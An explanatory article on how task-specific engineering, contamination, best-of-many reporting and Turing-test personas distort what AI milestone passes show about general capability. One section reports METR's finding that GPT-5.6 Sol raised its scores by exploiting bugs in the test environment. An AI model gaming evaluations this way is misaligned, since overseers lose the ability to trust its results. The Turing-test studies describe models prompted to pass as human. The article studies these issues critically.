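# AI milestones reached by task-specific engineering: what they still show about general capability

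## What a milestone is meant to show, and how aiming at it changes that

An AI milestone is a publicly named test or feat that people treat as a sign of wider ability once a machine passes it. Researchers have proposed many since the 1950s. In the Turing test, a machine has to hold a typed conversation well enough that a judge cannot tell it from a person. Winograd schemas test whether a machine can work out what an ambiguous pronoun in a sentence refers to. Other milestones involve games, such as beating the world chess champion or exploring every room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, or puzzles, such as the colored grids of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Exploring Montezuma's Revenge has little practical use, but it is interesting for what it suggests about *general capability*, the ability to do many kinds of task, including kinds the developers did not prepare for.

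Once a test becomes a known milestone, though, teams start to work on it specifically. Some of the passes that follow show little about capability outside the test, while others come from methods that work well beyond it, and the scores can look the same.

### From people to machines

AI milestones rest on an inference about people, which François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced ARC, explains using chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have acquired it with an ability to learn that would have served for many other skills. A stranger who plays well is therefore probably able in other ways too. People who treat a test as a milestone apply the same reasoning to machines, expecting a machine that passes to be able to do much else, as a person who passes can.

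In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities people use to play chess: reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. People assumed at the time that a program would need these general abilities to play at the top level, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without them. According to Chollet, neither the machine nor what its builders had learned applied beyond similar board games.

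In an OECD chapter on AI competitions, Cohn describes the idea of an "AI complete" problem, one at least as hard as AI in general, so that a solution to it could be used for any other AI challenge. Solving such a problem would show general capability. But the label fits open-ended problems, such as understanding language, and a milestone is a finite test with a scoring rule, which a program can satisfy without solving the underlying problem.

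In people, the skills come together because one learner acquired them all. An engineer can build one skill without the rest, and Chollet describes two ways to do it. The first is to write the solution by hand. An engineer who studies one type of IQ question can write a program that solves it, but all the intelligence involved is the engineer's. The second is to supply data. Given unlimited samples of play, a lookup table could master any video game by matching each new situation to the most similar one on file and returning the action stored there. Chollet's example from practice is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the team game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. But it handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

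An old complaint against this line of argument is that if every pass stops counting the moment it happens, no result could ever count. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, a chorus of critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that the complaint confuses the process of intelligence, which went on in the researchers, with its product, the chess program. That seems right for Deep Blue. But he also holds that no skill demonstrates intelligence unless the skill is itself the acquiring of skills across a broad range of tasks. This is defensible as a standard of proof but too strict as a rule about evidence, because passing a test with no known shortcut ought to raise one's estimate of the machine somewhat, even if it settles nothing. How much a pass shows therefore depends largely on whether a shortcut exists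 and whether the builders took it.

Psychologists who study animals have long faced the same difficulty. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which applies their methods to AI, describes how they interpret a success. They look into the animal's evolutionary history, previous training and familiarity with the apparatus, and try to rule out that it solved the task with a capacity other than the one being tested.

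### Four milestones in one question

Requiring several feats at once makes shortcuts harder. In January 2015, some 50 leading researchers met in Austin, Texas, to discuss a replacement for the Turing test, and settled on a competition with multiple events. One of the organizers explained in Scientific American that no single test will measure intelligence, just as no single test measures athletic ability.

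A well-known forecasting question takes a similar approach. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020 on Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict future events. (The site lists the author by first name only.) The question is about the first single AI system that can do four things, each of them easy for "a typical college-educated human":

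- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a chatbot contest for a program that judges cannot tell from a person in typed conversation;
- score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the "Winogrande" data set or a comparable one on which people reach at least 90%;
- reach the 75th percentile of that year's human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam, the American college entrance test, from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
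- learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The system must also be "unified". It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd schema, or to report its progress and name objects while it plays. The author includes this requirement to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" for tasks like these, in favor of "a single system applicable to many problems", and does not intend it as an extra demand for introspection.

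That clause excludes four separate programs behind one menu, but it still allows a single neural network that its developers trained on all four tasks and that does little else well. Only two of the conditions limit preparation. The SAT condition caps the number of exams and the Montezuma condition caps the hours of play, but a developer may prepare for the Turing test and the Winograd schemas without limit. Matuschak, an independent software researcher, judged in his public notes that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could meet every condition except Montezuma's Revenge if it were specially fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular purpose. He also thought that GPT-4 was already a weak and forgetful sort of general intelligence, so in his view a system could pass the tests without being general or be general without passing them.

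Metaculus originally titled the question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, with the same four conditions, and later gave it a milder title. At least one quotation of the question elsewhere leaves out the ten-exam limit, so anyone judging a claimed pass should check which wording applies. A public demonstration can resolve the question, and so can a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

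### Preparing for a test

*Targeting* is work done to pass one named test. It may go into the data, the training, the prompts, the code or the choice of which attempts to report, and much of it is legitimate. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines the use of knowledge about test tasks during training, which it distinguishes from the malpractice of training on the test data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, newer language models seemed more accurate than older ones for the same amount of computing. Once the researchers adjusted for this kind of training, old and new models followed the same curve, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, so legitimate preparation had been enough to make the newer models look better.

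*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a system's training data. The ten-exam limit in the Metaculus question guards against it. Searching for identical text catches only the crudest cases, because it misses paraphrased items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more careful check, which compared all 1,535 of the paper's training tasks with 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similarity of meaning.

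An *artifact* is an accidental pattern in a test that lets a system answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, if the correct noun in a set of Winograd schemas were usually the one that appears more often near the key word in ordinary text, a program could score well by counting how often words appear together, without understanding the sentences.

*Overfitting* means fitting a system to the peculiarities of particular items, so that it does better on them than on fresh items of the same kind. The usual protection is a *held-out test*, a set of items that the developers do not see until scoring. Repeated use weakens this protection because scores give developers information about the hidden items. A team that submits fifty versions and keeps the best has used that information, even if it has never read the items. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents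 that exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists repeated queries to one held-out set among the ways that test information reaches a model.

None of these safeguards shows *transfer*, which is success on tasks other than the ones a system was prepared for. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the description "green". It also fits "grue", which covers things examined before some future date if they are green, and all other things if they are blue. The two descriptions imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, a high score on a legal test fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at questions about a text supplied with the question". Both descriptions predict the same results on every scored item, but different results when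 a lawyer needs current sources found and compared. Adding more items written to the same template may not show which description is right.

The *diagnostic value* of a milestone is how much learning that a system met it should change one's belief about general capability. It is calculated using a likelihood ratio, the probability of the pass if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Diagnostic value depends on the claim as well as the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies a lesson from the theory of educational testing, that more abstract conclusions need stronger supporting conditions, so a score that is good evidence of skill at Winograd schemas may be poor evidence of common sense. Agreement among tests supports a claim about general capability less than it seems to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) describes a hypothetical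 new benchmark whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other such benchmarks also do well on theirs. If the older benchmarks measured something else, the agreement is evidence that the new one does too.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary management, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds a point missing from that version, that the regularity was real but depended on the institutions in place when people collected the data. Likewise, the link between chess and general ability is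 real among players who had to learn the game as people do.

The law acts on milestones in two ways. One is selection, which needs no bad intent. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write the measure as the true goal plus noise. For a milestone, that makes the score $M = G + X$, where $G$ is ability and $X$ is whatever else moves the score. Anyone who picks out the highest $M$ picks out high $X$ along with high $G$. If the two are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected ability behind a score $m$ is

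$$E[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_X^2}\,m .$$

Suppose both standard deviations are 1. A system that scores 2 then has an expected ability of 1. If the methods in the field grow more varied, so that some happen to suit the test much better than others, and the standard deviation of $X$ rises to 2, a system with the same score has an expected ability of only 0.4. This effect requires only that many teams try and that the press reports the best result.

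Selection can also lead to systems unlike any for which the link between score and ability was observed, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the extremal form. A chess program is one example, since all the earlier evidence came from human players. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this form is harder to anticipate because nothing looks wrong while the optimization pressure is weak. The severity depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimizing the measure stays useful as long as the true goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail grows relatively heavier, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. For a milestone, this means that if a large gap between score and ability is more common than great ability, the record score will mostly reflect the gap.

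The other way is deliberate exploitation, where someone knows about the gap and works on it. In the example with both standard deviations at 1, if a team adds 1 point to its score through work that helps only on this test, the expected ability behind a score of 2 falls to 0.5, but an outsider who doesn't know about the work will still infer 1. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classroom example, the correlation between two tests falls after a teacher drills the pupils in test-taking. They add that the drilling need not leave the pupils worse off, and targeted AI work can likewise produce real progress while making the score a worse measure of ability. Testing on fresh questions of the same type removes the part of a score that came from luck with particular items, but not the part that came from drilling that type of question.

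### Three things a pass may be evidence for

Announcements of a pass tend to run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The most ambitious claim is that *this system is general*, and would do well on many tasks for which nobody prepared it. A pass is decent evidence for this if the developers never aimed the system at the test. If they targeted the test heavily, the pass adds little, and the evidence has to come from trying the same system on something else.

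A pass may instead show that *the method extends to other tasks*, even if the system that passed does not. The builders would have to train or adapt a new system for each task, but could use the same method. Deep Blue's method did not extend beyond similar board games. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he knew of no application outside board games for AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs of 2016 and 2017. Such judgments are always provisional, because the evidence on whether a method extends comes after the pass, sometimes years later.

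Or the pass may show that *the field can now engineer a system for a named task with little effort*. Matuschak's guess about a fine-tuned GPT-4 was a claim of this kind. A field that could do this for any named task could automate a great deal of work, one task at a time, without a general system. Chollet grants that task-specific performance is the right measure when the task is all one wants. For this claim, the effort matters as well as the score, because a pass that took a student a summer is good evidence for it, unlike one that took a large team ten years.

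## Finding out what was built for the test

An announcement that a system has passed a test usually gives its score and compares it with rivals. To interpret the result, readers also need to know how much of the work the developers did beforehand and how much they left to the system. The seven questions below, ordered from training to scoring, cover most of this.

1. Which training data resembled the test? The answer should cover practice on similar items as well as contamination.
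2. What *domain knowledge* did the developers build in? These are facts about one particular task that people write into a system by hand, such as the equation behind a set of measurements. The system deserves no credit for what those facts supply.
3. What could the system see that a human test-taker could not? In December 2025 Sup AI (2025) claimed a record 52.15% on Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of 2,500 expert-written questions, with web search switched on. A search can turn up pages that discuss the questions.
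4. Who wrote the prompts and the *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory, gives it tools and carries out its actions? If the developers wrote them for this test, some of the planning is theirs.
5. How many attempts or versions of the model did the developers try, and which did they report?
6. What did the result cost, in computing and in people's time?
7. Who ran the scoring, and on which items? ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* treats scores as self-reported unless its own staff ran the system on puzzles kept from the public. It also matters who wrote the test. EIN Presswire's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) announces a test on which the research team's own method beat the leading language models.

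### A scale of targeting

The answers place a system somewhere between a general system that gets only the instructions and a program written for each item.

| What the developers supply | What a pass then supports |
|---|---|
| A general system and the test's instructions | The system already had the ability, and may well have others like it |
| A general-purpose harness, with tools such as web search or code execution | The same, but for the model and harness together |
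| Prompts or a harness written for this test | The model can carry out the steps once people have supplied the plan |
| Training on data that resembles the test | The training method can teach this skill; other skills need separate tests |
| A program for this type of item | Engineers understand the type well enough to automate it |
| A program for each item | Each item has a solution that somebody can write down in advance |

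Sup AI's entry belongs near the top of the table if the company's account is right. Its software sends each question to several general models, combines their answers and retries when confidence is low, and the company says it used its ordinary chat settings for the test. The score is therefore better evidence about the combined system than about any one model in it. Sup AI did the scoring itself, on 1,369 randomly chosen questions.

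The rows are only roughly in order, because a long prompt full of hints can contribute more to a result than a little extra training. The top row also depends on the answer to the first question, because a model given only instructions during the test may already have been trained on similar items for months.

### Unizen AI's score on ASI-Bench

The last claim in the table, from November 2026, concerns *ASI-Bench*. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives AI systems 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields, each at four levels of guidance. In one project, the system receives observations of a changing two-dimensional pattern and has to predict its future state. At level B1, the prompt gives the governing equation and the numerical method, down to the integration formulas. At B2, it describes only the class of equation and some suitable methods, and at B3 it gives just the data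 and the goal. B4 adds distractions to B3, including misleading guesses about the equation and chatter about sports. The data, required outputs and scoring are the same at every level, so the drop in a system's score from B1 to B3 measures how much it relied on people for the method.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness. The average score fell from 50.91 at B1 to 29.10 at B2 and 26.62 at B3. The best B1 score was 72.29, from a single run of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the best B3 score was 51.60, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its "ultra" reasoning setting.

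On 4 November 2026 Unizen AI, a Swedish company, announced that its engine had scored 79.86 overall, ahead of all 18 combinations at every level. The score is unofficial. Unizen ran the benchmark's public scoring software itself, on public task instances whose reference answers anyone can look up, and the benchmark's organizers have not checked the result.

Unizen answers most of the seven questions openly. It worked out a method for each task in advance and wrote it as code, such as a physics solver. The engine uses no language model when it runs and does not read the prompts, so comparing its scores between levels measures nothing. It scored almost the same with the full method in the prompt (79.87) as without it (79.92), which Unizen attributes to the design.

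The prompts still matter when choosing what to compare the engine with. Unizen's lead over the best published score is 28.32 points at B3 but only 7.58 at B1. B1 is the closer match because there the general systems also started with a method somebody else had worked out. Even at B1, though, they had to write and debug the code during the test, while Unizen's code had been written and debugged beforehand.

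A high score from such solvers is unsurprising, because a purpose-written program can solve every task in ASI-Bench. Zhou and colleagues checked a reference solution for each task, and they require anyone who contributes a new task to supply a program that generates the reference result. The benchmark tests the difficulty of getting from the goal to the program, and that work was already done before the engine was tested.

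Unizen stresses that every score has a receipt, secured by a chain of cryptographic hashes. The receipts help to show that the scorer produced the reported numbers, but not how closely the company fitted its solvers to the public instances. The most useful check would be a run on the benchmark's private instances, since a solver that computes its answers should do about as well on those. Unizen declined, citing intellectual property, because it would have had to hand over the engine's outputs. The worry has some basis, since the benchmark's code repository belongs to Apex Intelligence, a lab that builds AI systems for research.

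The cost comparison has the same flaw as the B3 comparison. Unizen reports a cost of $0.20 for its run, compared with about $1,550 for the system with the best B3 score. The $0.20 covers electricity and wear on a laptop but not the work of building 60 solvers, while the $1,550 includes the work a general system does to find its methods during the run.

The result is therefore very weak evidence that Unizen has a general system. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, because a company with enough skilled engineers could have produced it with or without one. The method extends to any task for which somebody is willing to build a solver. To judge whether the field can now build such solvers with little labor, we would need to know how many hours each one took and who wrote it. The chief executive says that the company builds its methods by "drawing on the full spectrum of frontier AI", which may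 or may not mean that AI models wrote some of the code. If they wrote most of it with little help, that would be a more interesting result than the score, and it would be evidence of what those models can do.

### Reporting the best of many

Developers can also target a test after training, by choosing which result to publish. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena (later called LMArena), a website where users submit a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry method, which assumes that one model's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 17-point lead over another would win about 52% of the votes between them.

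Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 models. Each measured score $\hat\beta_k$ contains some luck, because it rests on a limited number of votes, and so

$$E[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)] > E[\hat\beta_k].$$

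Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the live site twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and models from four other companies or labs ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance would produce a gap like this, and a company that could hide the lower score would have gained those places without improving its model. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above the model's true level on average.

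Real versions of a model differ, which adds to the effect. Singh and colleagues entered two release candidates of another model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Part of such a gap may be a real difference in how much voters like the answers. Choosing a version on that basis yields a model that voters prefer, but it may be no better at anything else. Several of the authors work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome. They disclose this and describe their experiment in enough detail for others to repeat it.

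Llama 4 itself shows a simpler problem, that the model tested may differ from the model released. Meta's launch announcement of April 2025 credited Llama 4 Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena's operators later said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, quotes both statements. The operators published more than 2,000 of the version's contests, and The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AiNews reported that the downloadable version ranked below several older rivals on LMArena, including GPT-4o.

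heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not forbid customized entries and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. The word was easy to miss, and it didn't tell readers that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download. Anyone checking a claim should compare the exact name of the version tested with the name of the version released.

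*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) draws a broader lesson from the work of Singh and colleagues, suggesting that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries. That fairly describes what Meta's custom version was good at, but it goes too far if applied to every vote, because users can sometimes tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

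### When the model exploits the scorer

A score can mislead even if the developers did nothing to prepare for the test, because a capable model can find its own way around the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It considers a model to be cheating when the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

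The estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the suite's few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

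Asking how a result was scored therefore also means asking whether anyone read what the system did and how they counted the runs in which it broke the rules. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators could test the same model on the same tasks and detect different amounts of cheating.

### Dividing the credit

Once a reader knows what went into a system, an *ablation* can show which parts contributed to its score. Researchers remove one component, keep everything else the same and measure how far the score falls. Singh and colleagues did this for training data, keeping the amount of training fixed and changing only the share of data that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of questions in the style of the site. The benefit on other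 tasks was small. Measuring other tasks is just as important, because a component that helps on one test and hardly anywhere else is targeting, whatever its developers intended.

Swapping a component can also show how much it contributes to a score. In the ASI-Bench results, the model MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 16.17 overall in the MiMo Code harness and 23.25 in Claude Code, a harness from Anthropic. The same swap made almost no difference for Kimi K3, which scored 36.22 in Kimi Code and 37.09 in Claude Code. Harnesses also change scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles, so one cannot assume in advance how much of a result is due to the model. Sometimes an ablation shows that the most publicized part of a system contributed less than was thought, as it did for the unusual architecture of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small puzzle-solving network.

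Removing parts one at a time can mislead when they do the same job. Suppose that web search and repeated attempts each enable a system to answer the same hard questions. Removing either one barely lowers the score, because the other makes up for it, so both look unimportant. Removing everything made for the test at once is more informative, and it would be the most useful ablation if developers published only one.

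### When the developers disclose nothing

Many announcements answer none of the questions. AI Search Inc.'s *iAsk Ai Beats Every Other AI in Accuracy* (2024) declared, based on one multiple-choice benchmark, that the company's search engine was the first AI to reach an "Expert AGI" level. It described the benchmark and the rivals, but not the training data, the prompts or the number of attempts.

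A developer's silence about how it prepared a system for a test is weak evidence that the system was targeted at that test. A developer whose system passed without special preparation has a good reason to say so, because that makes the pass more impressive. But developers may also stay silent to protect trade secrets or keep a press release short. Suppose half of all passes come from heavily targeted systems, and developers say nothing about preparation in 80% of those cases and 40% of the others. Silence then raises the probability of heavy targeting from one-half to two-thirds.

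That is enough to remove most of the pass's value. Say that a general system would pass 90% of the time, and that a narrow one would pass 80% of the time with heavy targeting and 10% without it. If the developers had shown that they did no targeting, the likelihood ratio in favor of generality would be 9. After silence it is

$$\frac{0.9}{\tfrac{2}{3}(0.8)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.1)} \approx 1.6 .$$

The numbers are invented, but the ratio stays low for any test that a narrow system can pass with enough preparation. An announcement that gives no details of that preparation should therefore change one's view only slightly until someone else measures the system. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and listed the developer's self-reported result alongside its own measurements. An outside evaluation can't show what the developers trained on, but it does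 establish who chose the prompts, how many attempts counted and which version of the model was tested.

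## Judged conversations: personas and the handling of judges in Turing tests

In a Turing test, a judge decides after a few minutes of typing whether the other party is human, with no answer key to check against. Developers can raise a program's score by making it better at conversation, or by giving it a character whose faults look natural, so that the judge forgives its bad answers. Programmers have used such characters since the 1960s, and the language models that pass the test today have them too.

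### How judges produce a score

In the three-party version of the test, a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it, so a rate of 50% means judges cannot tell the two apart. In the two-party version, a judge talks to either a person or a machine and says which it is. This version is easier to run, but the result also depends on how trusting the judges are, since judges who call everybody human would pass any program.

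In his 1950 paper, Alan Turing described a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine in the man's place. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) accordingly uses the judges' performance in the all-human game as the standard. Turing did not set a percentage for passing. The 30% threshold in many press reports comes from a separate passage, in which he predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines and not part of the test.

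A standard of 50% has its own weakness, because careless judges also produce that score. Suppose that a fraction $g$ of verdicts are coin tosses and that the machine wins a share $w$ of the others. Its win rate is then

$$W = \tfrac{g}{2} + (1-g)\,w .$$

If judges always guess at random, any program will score about 50%. Researchers can check for guessing by including a program that ought to lose. In the three-party study described below, a 1960s chatbot won 23% of its games. A random guess would give it a win half the time, so at most 46% of the verdicts in its games were random guesses. Guessing also pulls scores toward 50%, so it can't explain a score well above 50%.

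Small samples can also produce a false pass. *Cultural Competence in Context* reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finland (2026), although the researchers had expected the language and culture to give it away. Judges were right in 17 of 36 final verdicts, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so judges with a modest ability to spot the model could easily have produced the same result.

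### Characters that excuse a bad answer

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, in 1966. Its most famous script played a psychotherapist. The program looked for key words, swapped "my" for "your" and returned the user's statement as a question. The role of therapist hid the fact that the program had no knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum chose it because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one party can act as if he knew almost nothing about the world.

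PARRY, a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues described in 1972, simulated a paranoid patient. Colby meant it as a model of paranoia, but the role also hid the program's failures, because an evasive or hostile reply to a question it had misinterpreted looked like a symptom. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients did about as well as chance at telling them apart.

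The businessman Hugh Loebner then paid for an annual contest, first held in Boston in 1991, in which each program had to discuss only one topic, chosen by its author. Joseph Weintraub won with PC Therapist, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges took it for a person. On that topic, a reply that ignores the question can pass for wit. The rules also barred judges from using trickery, which ruled out the kind of question most likely to expose a program. Three judges mistook a human expert on Shakespeare for a machine, at least one because the expert knew so much.

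Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who had helped oversee the contest, criticized it in a 1994 essay, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. He argued that the field was so far from the goal that a prize would reward tricks rather than research. He compared it to a prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day, which people would have tried to win by jumping with better springs. Loebner replied that his main aim had been to develop the test itself, which nobody had formally run before, and that the contest had made it widely known. Both had a point. The contest showed how easily a program could fool judges, though Loebner had hoped to learn about machines. The organizers later dropped the restriction to one topic. Jones and Bergen (2023) report in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that the organizers gave smaller prizes every year but never awarded the grand prize before the contest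 ended in 2020.

Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, made headlines in June 2014. At an event that the University of Reading organized at the Royal Society in London, 30 judges held five-minute typed chats, and ten of them (33%) took the program for a human. The organizers declared a pass because they had used Turing's 30% prediction as the threshold, which the program exceeded by only one judge. Judges could attribute the program's ignorance to the boy's age and its poor grammar to his having learned English as a second language. This persona would not help a program do anything except pass for a boy like him.

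### Language models with and without a persona

The strongest evidence that a machine can now pass comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness. A judge saw two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to decide which was which. The researchers analyzed 1,023 games.

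The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and a version of ELIZA. The prompt for every language model described the situation as a Turing test, instructed the model to convince the judge that it was human, and included the game's instructions and some recent news. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played some games with this minimal prompt and others with a *persona prompt*, which tells a model which human character to play. The character here was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

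| Machine and prompt | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When the models used the persona, judges in both groups chose GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human significantly more often than chance. Only the Prolific judges did so for LLaMa, though the undergraduates did not identify it significantly better than chance. Without the persona, the undergraduates chose each model as the human significantly less often than chance. Among Prolific judges, the rates were not significantly below 50%, so a study that used only those judges could have declared a pass for the minimal prompt too.

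ELIZA's scores make the 2014 threshold look very low. It scored 27% among Prolific judges, three points below the 30% that the London organizers had required. It also did about as well as GPT-4o with the minimal prompt, although GPT-4o can do far more. Some judges chose ELIZA because it didn't fit their idea of an AI system; one wrote that an AI would not be so rude.

Judges relied mostly on how the other party conversed. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, their most common reasons concerned linguistic style, such as a typo (27%), and the flow of the conversation (23%). A lack of knowledge was one of the best signs of a real human. A model therefore has to withhold some answers it could give, so the test can't be a simple measure of intelligence.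 Jones and Bergen suggest calling it a test of humanlikeness instead.

### Whether the persona did the work

These results may be due mainly to the persona, as Goostman's were, with judges fooled by slang and typing errors. Alternatively, the persona may have allowed the models to use an ability they already had and weaker programs lack. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by giving weaker models the same persona. If those models do just as well, the stronger models' extra ability contributed little.

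Jones and Bergen have run this comparison twice in two-party tests, with conflicting results. In their 2023 study, a public test that recruited players through social media, the best prompt described a young, blunt, "kind of sassy" person who spelled badly, was poor at math and knew no foreign languages. Like Goostman's, the character had excuses for ignorance. With this prompt, GPT-4 passed as human in 50% of 855 games, while the older GPT-3.5 passed in only 14% of 28 games. This suggests the persona works only for a strong enough model.

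But Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 a slightly adapted version of the prompt and randomly assigned 500 paid participants to roles. GPT-4 passed as human in 54% of games and GPT-3.5 in 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ELIZA passed in 22% and real people in 67%.

The second study used a later version of GPT-3.5 and a different kind of judge, and either may have contributed to the jump in GPT-3.5's score from 14% to 50%. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the jump, even with only 28 games in the first study. Practice among the judges doesn't explain it either, because the 2023 rate was almost as low (16%) when the judge was playing for the first time. The second study's result deserves more weight because the study used random assignment and had more GPT-3.5 games. If the result is right,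 a persona can lift any fluent language model to about the same level in a short two-party chat, and GPT-4's many other advantages over GPT-3.5 hardly affected the score. Fluency still mattered, as ELIZA's much lower score shows.

The 2026 study did not include the same comparison in its main experiments. Jones and Bergen chose GPT-4.5, LLaMa and the persona after exploratory work with seven models and five prompts, and they gave GPT-4o only the minimal prompt. Other experiments suggest that GPT-4o would have done much better with a persona. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, the expanded version of the 2024 paper, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the earlier persona in a two-party test with undergraduates. It passed as human 77% of the time, compared with 71% for real people. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones asked 50 people to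 read chat transcripts. The readers took GPT-4o for a human 84% of the time when it had an informal persona, 64% with a sarcastic one and 30% with a minimal prompt.

Most of the gap between GPT-4.5's 73% and GPT-4o's 21% comes from the difference in their prompts rather than from progress between the two models. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 scored 36%, and neither model did significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

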